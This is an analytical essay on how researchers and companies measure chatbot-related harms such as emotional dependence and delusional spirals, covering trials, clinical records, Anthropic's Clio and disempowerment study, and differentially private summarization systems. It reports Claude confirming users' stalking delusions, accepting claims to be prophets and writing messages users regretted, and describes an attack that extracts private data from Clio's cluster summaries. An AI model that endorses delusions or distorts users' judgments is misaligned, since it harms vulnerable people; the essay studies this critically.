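The trial contains some evidence that different kinds of people chose to use ChatGPT for different amounts of time. Participants who had less contact with others at the start later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). Longer use was also associated with a decline in contact with others (−0.217), though use accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change.

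Comparing the trial with the platform data shows how misleading such choices can be. In a preliminary sample of about 400,000 ordinary conversations, most classifiers fired three to ten times as often in voice as in text. When the trial assigned voice at random, there was no clear sign that voice made people more emotional, and ChatGPT's own replies triggered the classifiers more often in text. Phang and colleagues infer that people who want emotional conversation choose voice.

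*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed users of the role-play service Character.AI twice and found that sustained companionship with chatbots predicted lower well-being through less contact with people. Surveying the same people twice gives some evidence of what came first, but a user who was withdrawing from friends for another reason would show the same pattern. To test whether heavy use causes dependence, researchers could ask a random selection of heavy users to cut down and compare them with heavy users who carry on as before. This would also be easier to justify than assigning people to use a chatbot for hours.

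The trial is even less informative about the most severe cases. Its heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, while Brooks averaged about 14 hours. More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the study, and those who did were willing to fill in questionnaires for a month for $100. A month may also be too short for dependence to develop.

### Whether flags track harm

A classifier can label every message correctly and still be a poor guide to who is being harmed. Checking this requires a separate measure of how each person is doing, which the trial had. Participants who were lonelier or less social at the start triggered the classifiers more often. But Phang and colleagues found no similar pattern for people who initially reported more dependence or problematic use, even though several of the classifiers are designed to detect dependence. The heaviest users both triggered the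 classifiers more and reported more dependence by the end, so the labels carry some information. Much of that information may reflect how much people use the chatbot, which a company can measure without reading any conversations.

Fang and colleagues' results suggest one reason for the gap. Among heavy users, non-personal conversations were associated with more emotional dependence than conversations on topics the users chose freely. Fang and colleagues also describe a type of dependent user who asks for advice, explanations and decisions but shows little emotion. A cascade that starts with questions about loneliness and vulnerability is likely to miss many of these users.

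The platform survey offers a limited check on the classifiers. Of the 4,076 respondents, only about 400 could be matched with enough English conversations. Those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often, including the ones for affection and seeking support. The labels therefore agree to some extent with how people describe the relationship, but considering a chatbot a friend is not in itself harmful.

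A later study, *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026), linked people's answers on a standard depression questionnaire to 187,093 of their conversations. It cautions that predictions from language may be too weak to justify clinical screening of private histories. Screening for delusional spirals would be harder, because they are much rarer than depression.

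### Violent stories and depressed users

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) followed 102 Australian adults for two weeks. All had used companion apps before, and the researchers excluded people with serious mental health conditions. Participants chatted with characters on an imitation of Character.AI for about ten minutes a day in the first week, then stopped for the second. They completed the depression questionnaire at the start, after the first week and at the end. OpenAI's moderation tool, a general filter for harmful content, screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two researchers checked the ones it flagged.

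The team sorted participants into four groups by their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety.

| Group at the start | People | Exchanges flagged | Depression score over 14 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low on all three | 57 | 24% | No clear change |
| Mainly anxious | 12 | 6% | No clear change |
| Lonely and anxious, moderately depressed | 10 | 11% | Fell |
| High on all three | 23 | 9% | Fell |

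The healthiest group had by far the most flagged interactions and did not get worse. Deng and colleagues conclude that users with more flags did not necessarily fare worse, and that the number of flags is a poor measure of severity.

This is a useful warning about content filters, but it does not show that flags for dependence would fail too. About 97% of the flags were for violence or harassment, and many came from role-play. One participant narrated cutting off an opponent's head with the encouragement of an anime villain. Another exchange was flagged as harassment for mocking powerful people as "fat cats". A company that treated such flags as signs of distress would spend most of its effort on people enjoying violent role-play. Self-harm flags, which are more relevant, made up 0.6% of exchanges in the most distressed group and 0.4% in the healthiest. The difference is in the expected direction,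 but these percentages represent only 26 and 36 exchanges respectively, and a few talkative users could have produced it.

The study also compared only groups, so the published comparison would not show whether the people with the most flags in each group became more depressed. The improvement in the two most depressed groups may be partly regression to the mean, since people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time. One of these groups, the ten lonely and anxious users, apparently worsened after the chats stopped, but this could easily be chance. The paper reports the change as significant, with a p-value of 0.040, but the test statistic beside it, 1.05, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.29.

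### Thirty-eight patients in Danish records

Medical records let researchers start with cases of harm and look for chatbot use. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than ten million notes from the psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region, which serve about 1.4 million people. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025. The researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 common misspellings that ChatGPT had supplied. They found 181 notes about 126 patients, and two of the researchers read each note independently. Petrova (2026) describes the method in *AI and mental health*.

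Chatbot use seemed to have harmed 38 patients. Delusions worsened in 11 of them. Six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, in which patients used the chatbot to fixate on calories. The researchers also found 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, for example to understand their symptoms or to feel less lonely.

Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%, which coincidentally matches the figure OpenAI published for weekly signs of psychosis or mania. The Danish figure covers psychiatric patients over almost three years, and the researchers could only count cases that a clinician had written down. Staff did not routinely ask patients about chatbots, and the search terms would miss a note that mentioned only Claude or Replika. Nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot. If a fifth did, the 38 cases would be 0.35% of users,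 and if a twentieth did, 1.4%.

The number of notes describing possible harm rose over the period, but Aarhus University's *New research* quotes Østergaard as saying that greater staff awareness probably accounted for part of the increase. He calls the known cases "the tip of the iceberg". The notes can't prove that chatbots caused the deterioration, since some of these patients might have become worse anyway.

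Unlike OpenAI's data, the records contain clinicians' observations of what happened to the patient. But they include only a sentence or two about the conversations, so nobody can check whether a classifier would have flagged them. They also cover only people who reached psychiatric care, which excludes someone who loses a job or a marriage over a chatbot but never sees a psychiatrist.

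## Anthropic's study of 1.5 million Claude conversations

The Danish researchers knew what had happened to their patients but had almost none of their conversations. Anthropic, by contrast, holds millions of conversations with Claude but knows little about its users' lives, and it mostly doesn't let its researchers read what users wrote. In January 2026 it published a study that used language models to look for harmful influence in 1.5 million of these conversations.

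### How Clio summarizes conversations

The study relied on Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) introduced and Anthropic has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Clio starts by extracting attributes from each conversation. A simple program computes some of them, such as the number of turns. A language model extracts others by answering questions about the conversation, such as what the user wanted, and is instructed to leave out private details.

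Clio then converts each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and sorts the embeddings into clusters, often thousands of them. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The minimum is adjustable, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on the system, gives 50 chats as an example. A model writes a title and summary for each cluster that is kept. Another model removes any summary that could identify a person or small group, and analysts see only the remaining titles and summaries.

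If the bookkeeper from the first section had used Claude, his question about his sister's text message might have fallen into a cluster called "seek advice on family conflicts". An analyst could see how many conversations the cluster contains and how long they tend to be, but not that the same man came back two nights later with the same question.

Tamkin and colleagues tested the privacy protections on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found identifying information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. This test doesn't provide a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which is hard to apply to free text.

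In accuracy tests, Clio sorted almost 20,000 artificial conversations into the right one of 20 broad topics 94% of the time, but this fell to 84% for a similar set on troubling subjects. The topics were common in the test data, so these results are weak evidence of how well Clio finds patterns that occur once in a thousand conversations. Reviewers compared 200 real conversations with their summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several subjects, where the summary left out some requests. A summary of a long coding session might therefore omit a user's remark that he has stopped seeing his friends.

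Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, because it only detects those that recur across many conversations. When Anthropic's safety staff look for abuse, they switch off Clio's minimum cluster size and final audit, and they can trace the results to individual accounts.

### What the study looked for

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) avoided much of the problem with rare patterns by having a model rate individual conversations before any clustering. They looked for "situational disempowerment", in which a person's beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not really their own, or their actions don't fit their values.

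Claude could disempower the bookkeeper in all three ways. Claude might agree that his sister's message proves she is plotting against him, which would distort his view of reality. He might ask whether he is a bad brother and adopt Claude's verdict as his own, which would distort his value judgment. Or Claude might write a message breaking off contact that he sends and later regrets, which would distort his actions.

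The researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what someone truly values. They compare this potential to the position of a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, and who could mislead the patient but usually doesn't. Actualized disempowerment requires evidence in the conversation that the distortion occurred. For example, the user says that Claude has opened their eyes to a conspiracy, or regrets having sent a message that Claude wrote.

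The researchers also rated four "amplifying factors" that might make disempowerment more likely: attachment to Claude, reliance on it, treating it as an authority, and vulnerability (such as isolation or a mental health crisis). Attachment and reliance together come closest to emotional dependence as defined in the first section. Severe reality distortion potential comes closest to a delusional spiral, but it is broader, covering both Claude confirming a delusion and Claude supplying fabricated information.

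The analysis had four stages. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those where the user had malicious aims. This reduced 1,499,397 conversations to 110,233, or 7.4%. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the seven scales. It also checked those with moderate or severe potential for signs of actualized harm. Next, it wrote structured descriptions of what Claude and the user had done. Finally, the researchers clustered these descriptions and had a model summarize each cluster.

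The study uses a cascade, like the one in OpenAI and MIT's study. The published rates come from the individual ratings, so a harm doesn't have to form a cluster to be counted. The descriptions depend on clusters, which averaged about 55 conversations for reality distortion. An unusual kind of delusion that appeared in five conversations would count towards the rate, but the descriptions would probably not mention it.

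### One week in December 2025

The conversations came from a random sample of consumer traffic between 12 and 19 December 2025. The table gives approximate rates from the summary that Anthropic published alongside the paper.

| Scale | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion potential | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment distortion potential | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
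| Action distortion potential | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |
| Vulnerability | 1 in 40 | 1 in 55 | 1 in 300 |
| Attachment | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 1,200 |
| Reliance and dependency | 1 in 150 | 1 in 450–500 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Authority projection | 1 in 175 | 1 in 8,500 | 1 in 3,900 |

About 1,140 conversations in the sample, or 0.076%, had severe reality distortion potential. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations. The vulnerability figure describes users' circumstances, not Claude's behavior, so most of the people it counts may have received good help.

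The model flagged actualized reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations, actualized action distortion in 0.018%, and actualized distortion of value judgments in none. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, since people often don't realize they have been misled or don't return to tell Claude. But they could check the classifiers for actualized harm on only a handful of real examples, and the rates are lower bounds only if the classifiers miss more cases than they wrongly flag.

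Anthropic's 0.076% is a share of conversations, while OpenAI's 0.07% for possible psychosis or mania is a share of users, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. If every user had ten conversations a week, the share of users with a severe conversation that week could range from 0.076%, if all of the affected users' conversations were severe, to 0.76%, if each severe conversation came from a different user. The study doesn't include the number of people involved.

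About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with about 5% for health and under 1% for software development. (Anthropic's summary gives a figure of about 9.5% for relationships.) Software accounted for about 40% of all conversations, so the overall rate of distortion potential could fall because more people used Claude for coding, even if the rate for relationship conversations stayed the same.

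According to the cluster summaries, in one group of the worst conversations Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were stalking the user, with replies such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In another, it accepted users' claims to be prophets or gods. But moderate or severe reality distortion was most often about what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude was much more likely to endorse a user's existing belief than to invent a falsehood.

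Most of the reality distortion clusters described conversations that escalated, with the user adding to the story each time Claude agreed. Distortions of value judgments and actions were usually stable, as users kept asking for verdicts or scripts. This is some of the best evidence that spirals can develop within a single conversation, but it is indirect because the researchers did not measure how each conversation changed from turn to turn. Instead, a model classified the 132 cluster summaries for reality distortion as escalating or not, and the researchers weighted the answers by cluster size.

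All four amplifying factors were associated with more disempowerment potential. However, the same model rated both the factors and the potential from the same text. If a distressed message makes the model more likely to rate Claude's reply as harmful, the two ratings will rise together even when the reply is harmless.

### How reliable the severe ratings are

Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's and that the screen kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. Neither figure measures the precision of the severe ratings.

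On a four-level scale, matching a human rating to within one level is easy. A program that rated every conversation mild would be off by more than one level only when the human chose severe. On ordinary traffic, it would be within one level more than 99% of the time, yet it would never identify a severe case.

The measure also doesn't capture the error that could most distort the headline rate. The model rated about 6,000 conversations moderate for reality distortion and 1,140 severe. If 600 of the conversations rated severe were really moderate, more than half of the severe ratings would be wrong, but they would all still be within one level of the correct rating.

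The paper's appendix describes a validation test in which one person rated 50 conversations on the seven scales. The model matched 74% of the 350 ratings exactly. The researchers included extra conversations that an earlier classifier had rated severe, because a random 50 would have contained almost none. They reported accuracy for each scale but not for each severity level, so readers can't tell how many of the model's severe ratings the person confirmed.

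Even that number would have been very uncertain. If the model had rated 12 of the 50 conversations severe for reality distortion and the person had confirmed nine, the precision would be 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from 47% to 91%. Only one person rated the conversations, so how often two people would agree is also unknown. The 50 conversations came from users who had sent feedback, and severe cases may be more common among them than in ordinary traffic. If so, precision would probably be lower in the December sample.

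The researchers tested the screen on 5,000 conversations, also from feedback data. It removed 12% of those that the stronger model rated moderate or severe on any scale, but a smaller share of the severe ones. No human judged these conversations, so if the screen and the stronger model both missed a delusion, the test counted this as a correct exclusion.

The cluster summaries contain some evidence of false positives. The authority scale should count only users who place Claude above themselves. But in the second most common pattern among the 539 conversations rated moderate or severe, users did the reverse, making Claude call them "Master" or play their servant. Under its instructions, the model should have rated these conversations "none". One cluster included code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". This scale was also the only one with more severe ratings than moderate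 ones, which suggests that the model applied it less reliably than the others. The error rate for reality distortion could be much lower, but the paper provides no comparable check.

Such mistakes are hard to notice when nobody can read the conversations. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged this after letting three outside research groups use the tool. The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public set of chatbot conversations that they could read. Some questions worked well there but produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. A classifier that Anthropic has checked only on feedback data could fail the same way.

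The confidence intervals don't reflect any of this. The interval for actualized reality distortion is narrow, 0.045% to 0.052%, because the sample is so large. It covers only sampling error, not errors in the model's labels. For severe reality distortion potential, the same kind of interval would be about 0.072% to 0.080%. If half of the severe ratings were wrong and the model had missed no severe cases, the true rate would be 0.038%, far outside that interval. The correction formula applied earlier to OpenAI's figures would help, but it requires error rates that Anthropic hasn't published.

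The intervals may be too narrow even for sampling error, because they treat every conversation as independent. When Anthropic filtered a later sample of 1 million conversations for unique users, about 639,000 remained, so many people appeared more than once. A few users with dozens of severe conversations could shift the rate noticeably.

### A year of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers used feedback data to study changes over a year. When users click thumbs up or thumbs down, they share the conversation with Anthropic, which keeps it longer. The researchers sampled 563,612 of these conversations from October 2024 to November 2025 and applied the same classifiers to all of them. Using the same classifiers avoids the problem with OpenAI's test scores, which changed between reports even for the same model.

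Moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common over the year, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The amplifying factors, especially vulnerability, also became more common. Actualized reality distortion reached about 1% of rated conversations in August and then partly declined. These percentages can't be compared directly with the December rates because users who rate conversations are not typical users.

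The increase began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months, so the new models can't be the whole explanation. People were also rating more conversations about personal matters, which may explain part of the increase, but the rates also rose within the riskiest subjects. Users may also have become more willing to tell Claude about their problems, or more vulnerable people may have started sending feedback.

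Better models could also have produced a rise without any additional harm. If Claude makes fewer coding mistakes, fewer people will click thumbs down to complain about code, and personal conversations will make up a larger share of the feedback. In the paper's monthly figures, thumbs-down ratings fell from 24.3% of the total in October 2024 to 16.3% a year later. If the only change had been fewer complaints about code, the share of every other kind of conversation would have risen by roughly a tenth, so this effect alone could not explain a much larger increase.

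Conversations that the model flagged as having moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion had a higher thumbs-up rate than the average of about 80%. The rate was also above average for conversations with actualized reality distortion, but well below average for those with actualized action distortion.

The contrast follows partly from the definitions, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that people regret what they did but not what they came to believe. The classifier often identified actualized action distortion by the user's regret, and regretful users naturally give lower ratings. It identified actualized reality distortion by statements of new conviction, such as thanking Claude for confirming a suspicion, and grateful users give higher ratings. The result for potential is more informative, because neither gratitude nor regret is part of its definition. It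 also means a company can't rely on thumbs-down ratings to find these conversations.

Sharma and colleagues then examined whether training might reward such replies. They used a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, to choose from 32 replies to each of 360 artificial prompts. The chosen replies were disempowering about as often as the replies overall. On these prompts, the training signal did not favour disempowerment but did little to discourage it.

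### One transcript at a time

The study's main limitation is that privacy restrictions confined the researchers to single transcripts. They could not see a user drift over several months, although they could see one conversation escalate over 100 exchanges. Most of the bookkeeper's conversations would probably be rated none or mild, and the four weeks would not be rated as a whole.

The limitation also affects the rating instructions. One example of moderate reliance is a user who returns three times in a day about the same conflict with a boss, and another is a user who discusses a relationship in 15 to 20 conversations over three months. A model that reads one transcript can recognize these patterns only if the user mentions them. The study will therefore tend to miss dependent users who keep coming back but don't say so.

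Some users refer to a longer history with Claude. The attachment clusters include people who kept "memory files", including anniversary dates, so that Claude could resume the same romantic relationship in each new conversation. Others wrote that they had waited a week to talk to it. A classifier could look for such references without linking accounts, though it would miss users who never mention their history with Claude.

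Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025) reports that an earlier Anthropic study also examined only groups of conversations, and that the company acknowledged this made emotional dependency difficult to study. In its summary of the disempowerment study, Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss patterns that develop over time. It proposes studying disempowerment at the user level.

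None of Anthropic's later studies described here follows individual users over time. *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), which produced the million-conversation sample, kept only one conversation per user. This prevents heavy users from dominating the results, but it also removes any sign of how a user changes across conversations. Anthropic proposes in that study to interview people after they receive guidance to learn what they did next. In the pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic drew a separate sample for each run from a fixed period in April and May 2026, so the pilot doesn't provide a history of each user either.

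The closest study is Anthropic's (2026) report on how people learn to use Claude, which analysed a week of traffic from February. According to PPC Land, people who had used Claude for at least six months succeeded in their conversations more often than newer users, even after adjusting for the type of task and other differences. The report compares different people at one point in time and covers success at tasks, not harm.

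Anthropic could make the same comparison for severe reality distortion or attachment by adding the age of the account to each conversation's attributes. If the rates were much higher among long-standing users, that would be reason to look for gradual harm. But users who stay for six months differ from those who leave. Users who became attached may be more likely to stay, which would raise the rate among older accounts even if nobody had changed. Users who lost a job or went to hospital after a spiral may have stopped using Claude, which would lower the rate among older accounts.

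Following the same accounts over time would avoid comparing different people, although users who left would still drop out of the data. OpenAI and MIT tracked accounts this way without anyone reading the conversations. Anthropic can already link Clio's results to accounts when it investigates abuse, so the obstacle to doing this in its research is mainly its own privacy rules rather than the technology.

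## Privacy guarantees and what they hide about small groups

Clio protects privacy with rules of thumb, which set no mathematical limit on how much a summary can reveal about one person. *URANIA* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, June 2025) introduces a similar system from Google researchers that does set such a limit, and presents it as the first to summarize chatbot conversations with end-to-end differential privacy. With this kind of protection, a company can safely publish how many users are in trouble, but it will struggle to discover a new kind of trouble while it affects few people.

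### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one record. Let D and D′ be two collections of conversations that are identical except that one contains a single extra conversation. Let M be a program that analyses a collection and adds some randomness to the result. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

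Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ exp(ε) × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

The first parameter, ε, limits how far one conversation can shift the probability of any result. If a result has a 10% chance without your conversation, including your conversation can raise that to at most 11% when ε is 0.1, and at most 27% when ε is 1. When ε is 5, the formula allows anything up to 100%. The second parameter, δ, allows the probability to exceed that limit by a small amount, typically far below one in a million.

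Urania's privacy guarantee protects each conversation, not each user. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history as an open problem. If someone has 100 conversations in the data, the guarantee for all of them together is up to 100 times weaker, so an ε of 0.1 can rise to 10. Protection is therefore weakest for heavy users, who matter most in a search for dependence and delusion.

### How Urania works

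Urania begins much as Clio does, by turning a summary of each conversation into an embedding. The next steps differ:

1. A clustering algorithm adds noise and releases only the centres of the clusters, so that no single conversation can noticeably move them. The system then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. The system adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips any cluster whose noisy size falls below a threshold.
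3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a language model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200. The system counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
4. A language model writes a title and a short description from those keywords alone.

Because of the last step, the guarantee does not depend on the model leaving out private details. The model that writes the description can't repeat a user's name, because it never receives the conversation. The keyword list also needs protection if it comes from users' conversations, so the system accepts only keywords that appear in enough of them. Each of these operations has its own ε, and the total ε is their sum.

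Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified Clio, which they wrote because Anthropic had not released Clio's code. They ran both on a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics also appeared in Urania's output. The first column below shows the sum of the separate values of ε.

| Total ε | Most that one conversation can multiply a result's probability | Topics captured |
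|---|---|---|
| No limit | No limit | 90.7% |
| 17 | 24 million | 72.3% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 46.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 27.1% |
| 5 | 148 | 7.8% |

The middle column gives worst-case leakage, and actual leakage may be far smaller. The strictest setting loses more than nine in ten topics but offers only a weak formal guarantee. The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at a total ε of 17 to about 300 at an ε of 5. When ε dropped from 17 to 14, the number of clusters fell by only 11%, but the share of topics captured fell by 36%. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering systematically excludes some types of conversation, but they could not determine which.

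The surviving descriptions are also vaguer. When a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian, the simplified Clio filed the conversation under "Russian Language Support and Communication". Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", possibly because "Russian" was not on the keyword list. A language model judge preferred Urania's summaries 62–70% of the time, but both systems averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when it scored them separately.

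Google has since used Urania on its own chatbot. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about creating and editing images, with a total ε of at most 0.04. Random sampling helps keep ε this low, because a conversation left out of the sample cannot affect the result. The team dropped clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. It could not check the labels against the conversations or see whether a user came back to the same subject, so the study misses trajectories, as Anthropic's does.

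*CALLIOPE* (Cohen, Doroshenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Google system that works better with a small ε. The system replaces the noisy clustering with a language model that proposes topics from privately selected keywords. If no keyword passes the privacy filter, the model proposes topics from its general knowledge. A list produced this way contains nothing learned from the users, so it can't reveal a problem that nobody expected, even though it may look sensible. Cohen and colleagues say that distinguishing real new trends from noise is still an open challenge.

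### Counting 560,000 people and describing 19

Differential privacy adds little error to a count of people with a condition. The simplest method adds noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which stays within 3/ε of zero 95% of the time. If OpenAI counted 560,000 users with possible signs of psychosis or mania and set ε to 1, the published number would usually be within 3 of that count. Each user adds at most one to the total, so the privacy guarantee covers the user's whole history.

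Privacy is a poor reason not to publish a regular series, because the added noise would be small even if the company published a count every week. To do so for a year with a total ε of 1, it would set each week's ε to 1/52, and the noise would usually stay below about 156 people. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the classifier's false-positive rate amounts to about 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users.

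Describing a group that an analyst discovers in the data is harder, because the description is itself information. Suppose that one user believes the lift in her building is passing her messages from a chatbot. A published category for that belief would expose her even with a noisy count beside it. The system must therefore publish a category only if its noisy count exceeds a threshold T, set so high that a group of one almost never passes. With Laplace noise, a group of one passes with probability ½ × exp(−ε(T − 1)). Setting this equal to δ gives

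T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ)) / ε

For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁸, T is 18.7, so a group needs roughly 19 users. Noise would still put a group of exactly 19 below T more than a third of the time. With ε = 0.1, the minimum rises to 179.

These figures assume that each user can belong to only one group. If each user's conversations can place them in up to c groups, the noise has to hide all of those contributions at once, and the threshold becomes

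T = 1 + c × ln(c/(2δ)) / ε

With c = 20 and the same ε and δ, a group needs about 415 users. The company could keep the minimum at 19 by counting each user in only one group, but it would then ignore most of what heavy users write about.

This affects new patterns most. Suppose a delusion starts with three users and the number doubles every week. With a minimum of 19, it could appear in the results in the fourth week, when it has 24 users, but with a minimum of 415, it would not appear until the ninth week, when it has 768. Even these estimates are optimistic for a system like Urania, because a small group must first get its own cluster. When Urania sorted the whole collection into about 300 clusters, 19 similar conversations would most likely have ended up in a much larger cluster.

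A company can avoid the threshold by naming the group before it looks at the data. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (Razeghi, 2026) describes a system that measures a fixed list of concepts, caps each user's total contribution and adds noise to the totals. If "user believes the chatbot is a prophet" is on the list from the start, its presence there reveals nothing about anyone, and the company can publish a noisy count even if the true number is 12. Fixed concepts also let the company compare months, whereas clusters found separately each month may not match. Razeghi tested the method on consumer complaints and reviews, with protection for whole users only on the reviews, so its accuracy on chats is unknown. The method also can't count a concept unless someone thought of it beforehand.

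### Sequences are rarer than their parts

The threshold is especially damaging for trajectories, because a long sequence can be rare even if every step is common. With 20 topics, there are 64 million possible sequences of six, so most users who pass through six topics will share their exact path with few or no others.

Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found this in *SHIP*, another Google system, which turns conversations into a protected table of categories. They tested whether it could recover the order of topics in artificial conversations. Even with ε at 10, the output was skewed towards short paths and missed the longer ones. The loss occurred while the system was identifying which paths existed, before it generated the final protected table. The test covered sequences within one session, and sequences across weeks of separate conversations would be more varied. Chen and colleagues suggest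 looking for representations that preserve order without treating every complete path as a separate category.

Known kinds of trajectory are simpler to handle. The company could define a pattern in advance, such as more late-night personal conversations and fewer mentions of friends over four weeks. It could then check each user's history internally and publish only a noisy count of the users who match. The bookkeeper from the first section would be included in that count, although nobody else followed his exact path. Differential privacy therefore hinders the discovery of new trajectories much more than the counting of known ones.

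### Why a protected result can't identify users

Differentially private output can't usefully identify individual users in trouble. Suppose a company produces a list of such users with a guarantee of ε = 1 for each user's whole history. Replacing a harmless history with a troubled one means removing one record and adding another, so the guarantee applies twice and the effective ε is 2. A troubled user is then at most exp(2), or about 7.4, times as likely as a harmless one to appear on the list, ignoring the tiny δ. If the list wrongly includes 0.1% of harmless users, it can include at most 0.74% of those in trouble. By comparison, the hypothetical classifier in the first section had a recall 80 times its false-positive rate.

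A larger ε would allow a better list but would give up the protection. The company would instead have to go back to the original conversations, which it still holds. The guarantee covers what the company publishes and does not limit what its staff can look up.

### Leaks from summaries without a guarantee

Two studies from 2026 tested what can leak from cluster summaries protected only by rules of thumb. *CLIOPATRA* reports an attack on a local copy of Clio. The researchers mixed invented medical chats with real ones from a public collection, then tried to learn a target's disease from the cluster summaries, knowing only the person's age, gender and one symptom. Among 1,000 chats, the attack produced an answer for 17% of targets when Clio used Anthropic's own models and for up to 65% when it used other language models. The answers were almost always right.

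The attack became less effective as the data grew. When the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed with Anthropic's models fell from 26% among 1,000 chats to 8% among 10,000 and 2% among 100,000. Anthropic's real samples are larger, so the risk to a typical user is probably even lower. But the remaining 2% were exposed with complete precision, and the study found that automatic privacy audits could miss serious leaks.

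Anthropic acknowledged the general risk and described measures it was exploring. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers had failed to re-identify any user or break its stated protections. *CLIOPATRA* counters that this audit did not consider malicious outsiders who know how a study is designed, a greater concern now that Anthropic lets external researchers use the tool. One of the paper's three researchers, Peter Kairouz, also helped to develop Urania, which gives him a stake in formal guarantees, but the leaks the paper measured don't depend on that stake.

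Mehta (2026), in *CanaryBench*, planted unique strings, such as invented email addresses, in about 60% of 3,000 artificial conversations and checked whether they appeared in cluster summaries that quoted examples. At least one string leaked in 50 of the 52 clusters that contained any (96.2%). No strings leaked when Mehta withheld clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and automatically removed text that looked like identifying details.

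The 96.2% figure mostly shows the danger of quoting users, which Clio's summaries are not meant to do. The perfect result after the fix is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter included patterns designed to match the planted strings and the test would not detect a leak in different words. The protection also cut the number of published clusters by 41%, from 54 to 32, and the missing ones were the smallest. Rules of thumb can therefore hide rare groups, as formal guarantees do, without offering the same assurance.

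### The case for richer descriptions

Tamkin and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that formal guarantees are difficult to apply to rich text, and that several imperfect safeguards in a row can catch each other's mistakes. Richer text is also more useful. A model limited to 200 general keywords could hardly have reported that Claude treated glitches and coincidences as proof of stalking, and a safety team would learn much less from "personal beliefs and technology".

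Liu and colleagues' leakage test found only a modest difference between the simplified Clio and Urania. They tried to detect from the summaries whether one sensitive conversation had been among 100. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.58 against the simplified Clio and 0.53 against Urania. However, they did not try to design an attack, and *CLIOPATRA* shows that leakage can be much worse when someone does.

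The value of a formal privacy guarantee depends on who reads the summaries. It adds little protection if the only readers are a small safety team that could look up the conversations anyway. It matters more if a summary is published online, where people who already know something about a user can read it. It would make sense for companies to publish noisy counts of harms they have defined in advance and to keep detailed descriptions in-house, with the access controls and audit logs that Mehta recommends.

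### When a company sells its records

Neither approach protects the stored conversations themselves. The role-play service Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and planned to auction its platform along with users' data. TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* reports that people talk with its characters for weeks or months and that the company stores every exchange. A researcher would need this kind of archive to study trajectories.

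In November, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, as Giella reports in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. California's attorney general said in a press release, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), that the sale would cover chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Each chat was linked to a user profile, and the data included risk scores for users the company had flagged. The attorneys general also pointed to a privacy policy that told users the company did not sell personal information. *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only bidder disclosed by then had been set up a day before it was selected.

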